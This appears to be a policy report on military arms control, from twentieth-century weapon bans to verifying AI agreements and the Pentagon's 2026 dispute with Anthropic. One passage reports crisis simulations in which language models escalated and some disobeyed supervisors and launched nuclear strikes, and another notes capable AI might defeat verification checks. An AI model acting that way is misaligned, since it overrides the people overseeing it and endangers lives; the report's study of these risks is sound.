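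There is good evidence from before the policy change that these laser weapons were not much use. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding one. The army sent two of its Stingray lasers to the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them. Human Rights Watch interviewed people involved in the programmes and concluded that guided weapons already did most of what lasers could do in a tank battle, and that lasers were too heavy, expensive and unreliable for smaller operations. The organisation was campaigning for a ban, so there is reason for some caution about its judgement, but Brigadier General Jack Nix also complained that the country had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and fielded almost nothing.

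The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted gun in October, after spending $23 million on it. Its spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said civilian leaders had found that the gun had little real value. The backpack was so heavy that the soldier carrying it could carry nothing else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. This may have been partly an excuse, because the army had planned to buy about 2,500 of the guns when the backpack was already that heavy. A special operations spokesman said in The Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* that those forces had given up another laser gun, the Dazer, before Perry's announcement, but he did not know why.

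Political pressure explains the timing better than the weapon's weight does. Sweden had proposed a protocol, more than twenty European countries supported it, and members of Congress wrote to Perry. The military also had a reason to want a ban, because a Chinese company had just displayed a laser at an arms fair and advertised that it could injure eyesight. Years earlier, when the worry was about Soviet lasers, an American official had said that battlefield lasers would have a "horrendous" effect on morale.

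The Pentagon also gave up very little under the ban. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that troops could still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. The protocol that governments adopted in Vienna that October used almost the same words as Perry's policy, banning the use and transfer of weapons designed to blind "unenhanced vision". Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* noted that the protocol still allowed lasers that attack optical equipment.

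Nobody in the Pentagon had much reason to defend the laser programmes as a group. In a May 1995 report, Human Rights Watch found them scattered among the services and saw no sign that the defence secretary's office had an overview. By the time the protocol banning blinding laser weapons took effect in July 1998, the Pentagon had cancelled several of them. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) says the Pentagon seemed to be turning others into "dazzlers", which are supposed to blind people only briefly. The United States ratified the protocol in 2009.

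### Landmines and Korea, 1997

Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on or disturbs them, and they keep doing so long after a war ends. President Clinton called for their eventual elimination in 1994. In April 1996 fifteen retired generals and admirals urged him to support a ban, which they described as humane and "militarily responsible" in an open letter in the New York Times. The signers included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the Gulf War; David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and James Hollingsworth, who had commanded American and South Korean troops in Korea. Hollingsworth thought that mines would hinder his own side's counterattacks.

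The serving chiefs disagreed, mostly because of Korea. North Korea had about a million soldiers, and Seoul was less than an hour's drive from the border. American plans relied on mines to slow a mass attack until reinforcements arrived. In July 1997 all the chiefs and regional commanders signed a letter to Congress opposing a bill that would have stopped American forces from laying new antipersonnel mines from 2000. It became known as the 64-star letter because sixteen four-star officers signed it. Other retired four-star officers also wrote against a ban that summer, so Clinton had famous soldiers on both sides, as did the senators debating the test ban two years later.

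The United States also had systems that scattered antitank mines together with antipersonnel mines, which stopped enemy soldiers from clearing the antitank ones by hand. Commanders expected to use these systems anywhere, so an exception for Korea would not have been enough. In the last days of the treaty negotiations in Oslo, the Americans asked for several years to phase out antipersonnel mines and for permission to keep the mixed systems, but the other governments refused to weaken the text.

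On 17 September 1997 Clinton announced that he would not sign the Mine Ban Treaty. He said the safety of American troops was "a line that I simply cannot cross". He told the Pentagon to find alternatives so that it could stop using antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and in Korea by 2006. More than 120 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa that December. The alternatives were not ready in time, and in 2004 George W. Bush dropped the aim of joining.

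The mines' usefulness is less clear. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that American forces had laid nearly 118,000 mines of all kinds in the Gulf War. The services could give it no evidence that these had killed or injured enemy soldiers, destroyed equipment or restricted enemy movement. An Iraqi commander may have avoided a minefield without leaving a record, and results from a desert war may not apply to Korea. Still, the chiefs based their position more on their plans than on results. The retired generals had similar experience but were no longer responsible for a war plan.

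This case differed from Nixon's in other ways besides the weapon's usefulness. The defence secretary sided against the chiefs in 1969, but William Cohen sided with them in 1997. Clinton had also avoided service in Vietnam and lost a public fight with the military over gay personnel in 1993, so he was badly placed to tell soldiers they did not need a weapon. Opinions of mines also change with the threat. In 2025, five European countries near Russia moved to leave the treaty.

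### A service built around gas, 1926

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. The United States had proposed the ban on gas, and General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, supported it. The Senate had unanimously approved an earlier treaty against gas in 1922, so the protocol ought to have passed easily.

The Chemical Warfare Service stood to lose most from the Geneva Protocol. The army created the service in 1918, and Congress made it permanent in 1920. Its chief, Major General Amos Fries, had spent years persuading people that gas was a normal weapon and even a humane one. About 2 per cent of the American soldiers wounded by gas in the First World War had died, compared with roughly a quarter of those hit by other weapons. The service and its allies organised veterans' groups, chemists and chemical companies against the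 protocol, and senators heard far more from them than from its supporters. The protocol's sponsors had too few votes to approve it and let it go back to committee in December 1926. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

Pershing's support for a ban suggests that the army could do without gas, but a ban would have left the Chemical Warfare Service responsible only for gas masks. Fries also had support that generals seldom get, from veterans who believed they knew about gas from experience and from chemical companies that feared for their industry. His campaign is the clearest of these cases of an organisation defending its own existence, but the Senate's suspicion of international commitments in the 1920s may have hurt the protocol as much.

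### What predicts the position

| Weapon | Evidence that forces planned to use it | Substitutes | Control over its effects | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons, 1969 | Stocks in pounds, not tons | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Very poor | Chiefs objected, then asked for defensive research |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes, none fully fielded | Guided weapons | Fairly good | Pentagon opposed a ban, then accepted a narrow one |
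| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | War plans for Korea and elsewhere | Not ready | Poor, though better for mines that destroy themselves | Chiefs opposed a ban |
| Poison gas, 1926 | Use in 1918 and a permanent service | Explosives | Poor, since it depends on the wind | The gas service opposed a ban, Pershing supported it |

The best predictors of whether the Joint Chiefs will resist a ban are whether they plan to use the weapon and whether they lack a substitute for it. How well soldiers can control whom the weapon harms matters much less than one might expect. The chiefs kept mines, which kill whoever steps on them, while the Pentagon gave up blinding lasers, which a soldier can aim at a particular person. Fear of the weapon in enemy hands doesn't always lead the chiefs to accept a ban either, since they kept mines even though mines and booby traps had killed many Americans in Vietnam.

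Four American cases can't prove much, especially since people remember them partly because their outcomes make good stories. They do suggest that a service with many other weapons can trade one away, as the chiefs in effect did in 1969, but that an office with only one weapon can't.

### How AI scores

AI's usefulness to armed forces makes it hard to ban. It is a set of methods that they can use for targeting, intelligence, supply and repairs. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a Pentagon strategy for linking its forces in which AI sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. A military chief who depends on such a system is unlikely to agree to give up AI. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible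 but that states might limit particular uses, depending partly on how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible people find it.

The military position therefore has to be worked out separately for each use of AI. Letting software decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons resembles germ warfare in 1969, because it adds little for a country whose officers can already launch them, and a mistake could be catastrophic. A drone that picks its own targets when jamming cuts its radio link is closer to the mines in Korea, because the obvious substitute, a human operator, cannot control the drone once the link is cut. Armed forces that expect to fight under jamming will probably resist a ban on such drones until they have another way to do the job.

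The difficulty of controlling AI ought to count against it more than it does. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in a later study of twelve newer models, some disobeyed their supervisors' commands and launched nuclear strikes. These results come from simulations with models that are already old, and they may not carry over to real systems. Even if they do, officers can hope that engineers will fix the software, whereas nobody could control how a disease spreads. They are likely to ask for better testing before they accept a ban.

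In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas argued that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the way the parts of a complicated system interact, and that promises of human control are largely inadequate against them. If he is right, commanders may come to distrust some of these systems, which would shift their position on a ban, but only after accidents have happened.

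AI has no single equivalent of the Chemical Warfare Service, though companies might play part of its role. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with several leading AI firms. A ban would threaten the survival of a company that makes only autonomous drones, much as a chemical weapons ban threatened Fries's service, and the company would have its own lobbyists to oppose it. A company that earns most of its money from office software could more easily accept the loss of one military contract.

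Nixon could give up germ weapons unilaterally because nuclear weapons still deterred a germ attack. A nuclear threat is much less believable against a rival that just has better drones, so a country is less likely to give up useful military AI unless its rivals do too. Verification then becomes important again. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors can measure physical things, such as the neutrons coming from a warhead, and that AI has no comparable test that experts would accept. The chiefs' remark about "zero capability" hardly mattered for germ weapons, which they were ready to lose, but it would be a strong objection to giving up a weapon they needed.

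The protocol on blinding lasers banned lasers designed to blind and left other military lasers alone, but this approach may be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. US Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited blinding lasers before any American unit depended on them. Turning a laser rangefinder into a weapon also takes a factory, while letting a drone fire without permission may take only a software update. A narrower ban is easier for the military to accept, but it depends more on what soldiers do with the equipment they are allowed to keep.

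## How agencies help to keep or end an agreement after it is adopted

Once a limit is in force, a head of government can easily overrule the security agencies' advice on whether to leave it. It is harder to make the agencies comply with a limit they dislike, because outsiders, and sometimes the country's own diplomats, may not know what the armed forces are doing.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

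The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons but changed its position in 1971, Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). After signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, the Soviet Union built the largest known biological weapons programme.

The Soviet defence ministry already had its own germ laboratories under its Fifteenth Directorate. In the early 1970s the leadership added Biopreparat, officially a civilian agency for medicines, and put generals in charge of it. Ken Alibek was its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard*, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. It lists the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the KGB as participants. The political leaders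 had approved the programme, so the generals were not defying them.

Alibek's list does not include the foreign ministry, which had to defend the Soviet record abroad. Most Soviet diplomats probably knew little about the programme, although by 1990 senior ones were helping to draft replies to Western complaints. According to The Spectator (1993), Mikhail Gorbachev flatly denied to British and American leaders that his country was doing offensive research.

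Western intelligence services had suspicions for years but little proof. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this explanation plausible, including Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger against germ weapons. President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak, as the Jamestown Foundation recounts.

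Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments complained privately, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. Kremlin papers described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that Soviet officials decided to keep hiding the programme. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts still claimed that the work was defensive. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

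American agencies may have made the Soviet breach more likely. In the late 1960s the US government ran a secret deception campaign that falsely implied it had a hidden germ weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports their view that this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their weapons work. If so, the campaign helped to undermine Nixon's 1969 renunciation of germ weapons. Nobody can say how much the campaign mattered, because Soviet officials had other reasons to distrust Washington.

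### What an intelligence estimate of monitoring contains

An intelligence estimate of monitoring sets out which violations of an agreement by another state a country could detect, how soon it could detect them and how confident its analysts would be. Analysts usually assess each provision separately. For example, they might have high confidence that they could count missile silos within weeks, but low confidence that they could find missiles in a warehouse.

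Political leaders have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate, so the estimate alone does not settle whether a treaty is verifiable. Under a widely used test that the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze proposed in the 1980s, a country should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond. A government using this test can accept a treaty even if small violations would go undetected.

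In 1979, the United States lost two listening posts in northern Iran that had picked up telemetry from Soviet missile launches in Kazakhstan. Telemetry is the radio signals sent from a missile to its engineers during a test flight. SALT II, the missile treaty for which President Carter was then seeking Senate votes, allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter or launch weight differed by more than 5 per cent from an existing type. Analysts needed the telemetry to check for such differences because satellite photographs were not reliable enough.

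The Iranian revolution closed both posts early that year. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, told senators in a closed session that it would take until 1984 to restore all the capability the United States had lost. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said publicly that it would take about a year to regain enough to verify SALT II adequately. The statements are compatible, because Turner was describing the whole lost capability and Brown only the part the treaty required. But opponents of the treaty could quote Turner's date without explaining the difference.

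Carter might have expected support from John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, but Glenn doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet missile tests without the posts, and he voted against the treaty in committee that November. The administration looked for replacements, including spy planes and listening stations in western China. China agreed to host the stations, but the arrangement was secret, so Carter could not cite it to reassure the public. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then ended the treaty's chances of ratification, so it is unknown whether the monitoring problem alone would have defeated it.

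Monitoring has a better record than these disputes suggest. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian forces, and test bans. It found no known major failure by the strongest widely used monitoring system for each type of agreement, though undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did fail. International inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections.

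Inspectors and intelligence services also need each other. Baker notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, relies partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites. An intelligence service may have a satellite picture of a suspicious building without knowing what is inside, and inspectors can go in and check once they know which building to visit.

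### Iran, 2015–2018

The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement although American military and intelligence leaders found that Iran was complying. An Iranian opposition group had exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then found that Iran had violated its obligations. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Barack Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, but Congress required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying.

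Donald Trump had promised to end the Iran nuclear deal, but in 2017 he reluctantly certified it twice on the advice of his senior officials. On 3 October that year, Defense Secretary James Mattis told the Senate Armed Services Committee that staying in the deal was in the country's interest. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran was not in material breach and that the deal had delayed Iran's nuclear development. A week earlier, he had warned senators that leaving without a breach would make other countries less willing to sign agreements with the United States. The intelligence agencies judged that the deal had lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from a few months to about a year.

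Trump refused to certify the Iran deal ten days after Mattis testified, and he withdrew on 8 May 2018. His administration argued, according to Wasil and colleagues, that the deal restricted the nuclear programme too little and ignored Iran's ballistic missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Some critics also thought Iran could still do nuclear work in secret. Most of these objections were to the deal's terms, so evidence that Iran was complying did not answer them.

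Military and intelligence support for the Iran nuclear deal may have delayed the American exit by a year. The secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, and the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, also advised Trump to stay in. In the spring of 2018 Trump replaced them with two opponents of the deal, Mike Pompeo and John Bolton, and withdrew from it soon afterwards. The defence secretary, Jim Mattis, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Joseph Dunford, were still in office and had not publicly changed their advice. This suggests that the generals' influence depended on civilian allies, although Trump might have withdrawn anyway.

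Iran began to reduce its compliance only as American sanctions grew heavier. In January 2019 the heads of the American intelligence agencies told the Senate that Iran was not doing the key work needed to build a bomb. Trump called them passive and naive. By then it was too late for their finding to restore the agreement, though it could still embarrass the president.

### The mine ban withdrawals of 2025–26

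Defence ministries took the lead when five European countries left the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits antipersonnel mines. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawal. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) argues that threats from Russia and Belarus had grown and that the four countries' forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Poland's formal notice of withdrawal, in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), adds that an enemy might exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Russia has never joined the treaty and has used these mines extensively in Ukraine.

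Two of the four ministers made this recommendation although their own commanders had seen no military need for it. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces had advised against leaving. Their chief, Lieutenant General Leonīds Kalniņš, said in *Defense minister sees no reason for Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention* (The Baltic Times, 2024) that mines do little against mechanised infantry and armoured units, and that watching minefields around the clock would take too many people. He preferred firepower, sensors and the mines the treaty allows, which soldiers set off by remote control. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, agreed.

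Fourteen months later, after a new assessment by his ministry and the armed forces, Sprūds proposed leaving the convention. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence proposes Latvia's withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that Latvia and its neighbours could start producing mines fairly quickly and that allies with troops in Latvia understood the decision. It also cites solidarity with the other countries in the region. It does not report whether the armed forces had changed their minds about how well mines work.

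Major General Andrus Merilo, the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, told a parliamentary committee that newer weapons could do as much as the banned mines or more, and that there was "currently no need" to leave the Ottawa Convention (ERR News, *EDF commander*). The defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, still signed the joint recommendation to withdraw, but said that it did not change the commander's assessment and that Estonia had no plans to use the mines. He wanted the countries of the region to decide together, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommend withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention* (2025).

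Finland's armed forces played a larger part in the country's decision to leave the Ottawa Convention. The government decided on 1 April 2025 to prepare to withdraw. According to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament* (2025), it based the decision on a report by the Defence Forces and on work by officials in two ministries. Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia. President Alexander Stubb explained the decision by the country's defence needs, but in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* he also said that Finland faced no immediate military threat.

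The treaty's exit rules help explain why governments acted before any such threat appeared. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the country is in an armed conflict at that point, the withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. Abramson (2026) reported in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Ukraine, a member at war, tried to suspend the treaty in July 2025, but the other members declared that the treaty does not allow suspension. A government that thinks it may want mines in a future war therefore has a reason to leave in peacetime, even if its generals do not want any yet.

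Parliaments approved withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, which bans landmines, by wide margins. In Latvia, the 14 members who voted no came from two parties (The Baltic Times, *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). In Lithuania, some critics were present but did not vote (LRT, *Lithuanian parliament votes overwhelmingly to leave landmine ban treaty*, 2025). Poland's defence minister said his country could not be "caged in a straitjacket" (Adnkronos, *Poland, towards withdrawal from the anti-personnel mine treaty, criticism from Nobel laureates*, 2025).

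| Country | Vote in parliament | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 for, 14 against | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107 for, none against | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81 for | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 for, 18 against | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413 for, 15 against in the lower house; 84 for, 1 against in the Senate | 20 February 2026 |

Critics replied that the mines would mostly hurt the countries' own people. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) called the parliamentary procedures "rushed" and pointed out that Finns and Poles still ask for help with explosives left from the Second World War. Former Polish president Lech Wałęsa and 100 other Nobel laureates appealed against the exits, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was "gravely concerned". The Finnish defence minister, Antti Häkkänen,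 answered that the aim was to protect civilians by making an invasion less likely, according to GDN Online's *Finnish parliament votes to exit landmines treaty due to Russia threat*.

An analysis on the UN humanitarian site ReliefWeb suggested that the governments were mainly signalling their resolve and gained little for their defence. That fits Estonia but not Finland or Poland. Finland destroyed its last million mines in 2015 and now plans to buy about a million new ones for €100 million, with domestic production by 2028, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. In March 2026, Poland announced plans for 14.7 million mines, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026).

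Military advice only partly explains these withdrawals. Russia had been at war in Ukraine for nearly two years when the Latvian forces recommended staying in the treaty. Liang (2025) noted in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* that by March 2025 American officials had also suggested that the United States might attach conditions to its defence of NATO allies. The neighbouring countries were also acting together by then, so none had to face the criticism alone. A commander who sees no need for a weapon gives politicians a reason to stay in a treaty that bans it, but in Estonia that mattered less than regional unity and freedom of choice.

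### What agencies would have to watch in an AI agreement

Under an agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems, intelligence services would mainly watch specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the training runs that use them to build new models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the work into checking what states declare and making sure they have not hidden anything. For example, a state might declare ten data centres truthfully but train a banned model in an undeclared eleventh.

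| What to watch | Clues from outside | What outsiders probably could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales and smuggling | Where every chip is and what it is doing |
| Data centres | Buildings, power use, heat and network traffic | Smaller sites, or ones that look like ordinary industry |
| Training runs | Unusual power use, or reports from employees | The purpose of the run and what the model can do |

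Inspectors can get some clues about what a data centre is doing from its power use, heat and network traffic without going inside, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes. But training a new model and answering customers' questions with an existing one both use a great deal of electricity, so power use may not show which is happening. The draft would therefore restrict how quickly chips can exchange data. Large-scale training usually needs many chips to share results constantly, while answering questions needs less of this, so slower connections could hinder banned training without disrupting permitted work. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had replaced the connections.

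Secret AI training is harder to detect than secret weapons programmes were because it takes less time. Suppose an intelligence service has a constant 30 per cent chance each year of finding a secret project. It would find a five-year project about 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but would catch a three-month training run in progress only about 9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7^0.25). These numbers are invented, and a very large project would be easier to find. But data centres take longer to build than models take to train, so an intelligence service has more time to detect the construction.

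*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that rogue data centres would be difficult to detect and recommends tracking the chips instead. Very few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle count the chips as they leave and track them to their owners. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace. Tracking chips is also much less useful for verifying a ban on autonomous weapons, because a finished model for a drone can run on modest hardware that nobody counts.

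*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes six layers of checks, so that one can catch what another misses. Chips could record their activity, devices could tap the traffic between them, and sensors could measure power use. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work, including spying and hacking. The Soviet germ programme supports using the human layers, since a scientist revealed what satellites could not. But relying on them is risky, because such a source may come forward late. Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the convention took effect.

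Intelligence services would want access to a rival's data centres but would have strong reasons to refuse it at home. Inspectors might copy a model, learn how it works or plant equipment to sabotage it. The data centre might also be used to process secret intelligence or plan military operations. Wasil and colleagues point to a precedent in which the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information.

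The draft treaty on superintelligence would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that are more sensitive, and would rely on automated checks and tighter security there. Agencies would probably find this easier to accept. But a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do so at a site it could call sensitive, as Moscow did in its military laboratories. The compromise would work only if automated checks could replace on-site inspectors, and some of the technology is unproven. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very difficult to build checks that could resist a highly capable AI system trying to defeat them.

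Baker is more hopeful. He points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He thinks that if engineers can develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, the remaining objections would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. His argument covers only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on unfinished research.

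He also advises governments to start with a limited system that they can strengthen later, since every strong nuclear system replaced a weaker one. The superpowers checked SALT I without inspectors, and took fifteen years to move from that to the on-site inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. If an AI agreement began with weak checks, governments would probably have to improve them much faster.

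## Who sets the rules for military AI in the United States

The Pentagon wrote most of the American rules on military AI itself, and it can rewrite them without asking Congress. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to hold it to stricter limits by refusing to let the armed forces use its software for two purposes, and the Pentagon shut the company out of defence contracts. Several senators, mostly Democrats, also tried to write stricter limits into law that year, but by early December Congress had not finished the bill that contained them.

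### Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles

The Pentagon sets the main rule, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department must test their hardware and software to reduce the risk of unintended attacks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese review of American policy, adds that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire.

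Outside a few exempt categories, an autonomous weapon must also pass a senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the only serving officer among the approvers, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon works under realistic conditions and that lawyers have examined it. Among the exempt weapons are those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in an urgent case.

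The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. The vagueness has a military reason, since an operator has far less time to think when shooting down a missile than when hunting tanks. But two officials could apply the term to the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the existing definitions.

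The department's 2020 ethical principles cover all its uses of AI, including office software. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles have no approval procedure of their own, so stopping a bad project depends on other rules, such as the directive.

### Why a military regulates itself

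Armed forces have practical reasons to restrict their own weapons. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that commanders want to avoid friendly fire, civilian deaths and attacks on the wrong target. She also said the public often underestimates how cautiously the military treats new technology. A record of testing and legal review also protects commanders if an attack leads to a prosecution.

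A department with its own rules can also argue that it doesn't need outside ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made this argument in February 2026, when he said the Pentagon already had many regulations on autonomous weapons (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*). The 2012 directive now helps the Pentagon keep Congress from setting the rules, though this doesn't prove that the Pentagon wrote it for that purpose.

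The officials who write these rules can change or drop them quickly. On 31 August 2026 the department's chief information officer approved an instruction on software that programmers write with AI, and it took effect eight days later. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. The department still writes cautious rules where faulty software would mainly hurt its own operations.

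### Hegseth's strategy and the rules that remain

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 prioritized speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring, and directed the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also called for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, which stop suppliers from forbidding any use the law allows. That month Hegseth told SpaceX employees that he would reject models that "won't allow you to fight wars". In February the United States declined to endorse the declaration of an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain.

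The strategy did not repeal the older rules, but it made some of them easier to get around.

| Limit | Status in mid-2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of Congress and the law of war | In force, and the new board cannot waive a statute | Congress, or the states that made the treaty |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, though Michael wants it updated | The Pentagon's leaders |
| Ethical principles of 2020 | Still part of the department's policy | The Pentagon's leaders |
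| A supplier's own terms of use | The department seeks contracts without them | The supplier and the department, by contract |

The directive's testing requirements are department policy, so the board can probably waive them too. The department also has less capacity to apply the rules it kept. The Arms Control Association reports that the department's 2027 budget request would cut the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions by two-thirds. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department expanded its list of AI suppliers for its most secret networks from one to eight without adding evaluators or lawyers to match. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so removing barriers has not produced everything Hegseth promised.

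Officials and legislators agree that the directive is out of date. At a Senate hearing in May, the Republican senator Joni Ernst worried that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had expected. The administration had asked to raise the budget of its working group on autonomous warfare from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. According to Fudan University, Michael told her that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, new threats and lessons from the war with Iran. His reasons would support either tightening the directive or loosening it.

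### The dispute with Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. By February 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier language model cleared for the department's classified networks, and the military also used it through software from the contractor Palantir.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human intervention. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Relations worsened after Anthropic asked how the military had used its model in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown, thought this was a reasonable question about new and unpredictable software, and told DefenseScoop that the dispute had become "a show, as opposed to a contract negotiation".

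Anthropic refused to change its position. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models within six months, as ABC Color's *Demócratas presentan una ley para limitar uso de la IA* (2026) reported. The same day, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The formal decision, which he signed on 3 March, ended Anthropic's contract and let the department bar other contractors from using the company's products in defence work.

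The armed forces kept using Claude after Trump's order. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used it through Palantir's system to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began the day after the order. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that the department was still using Anthropic's models in April. This continued use makes it harder to believe that the model itself was an urgent danger, although the military may have had no replacement ready during the war.

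### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for the company. It held that the designation was invalid under one of those laws, a section of the code that governs the armed forces, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

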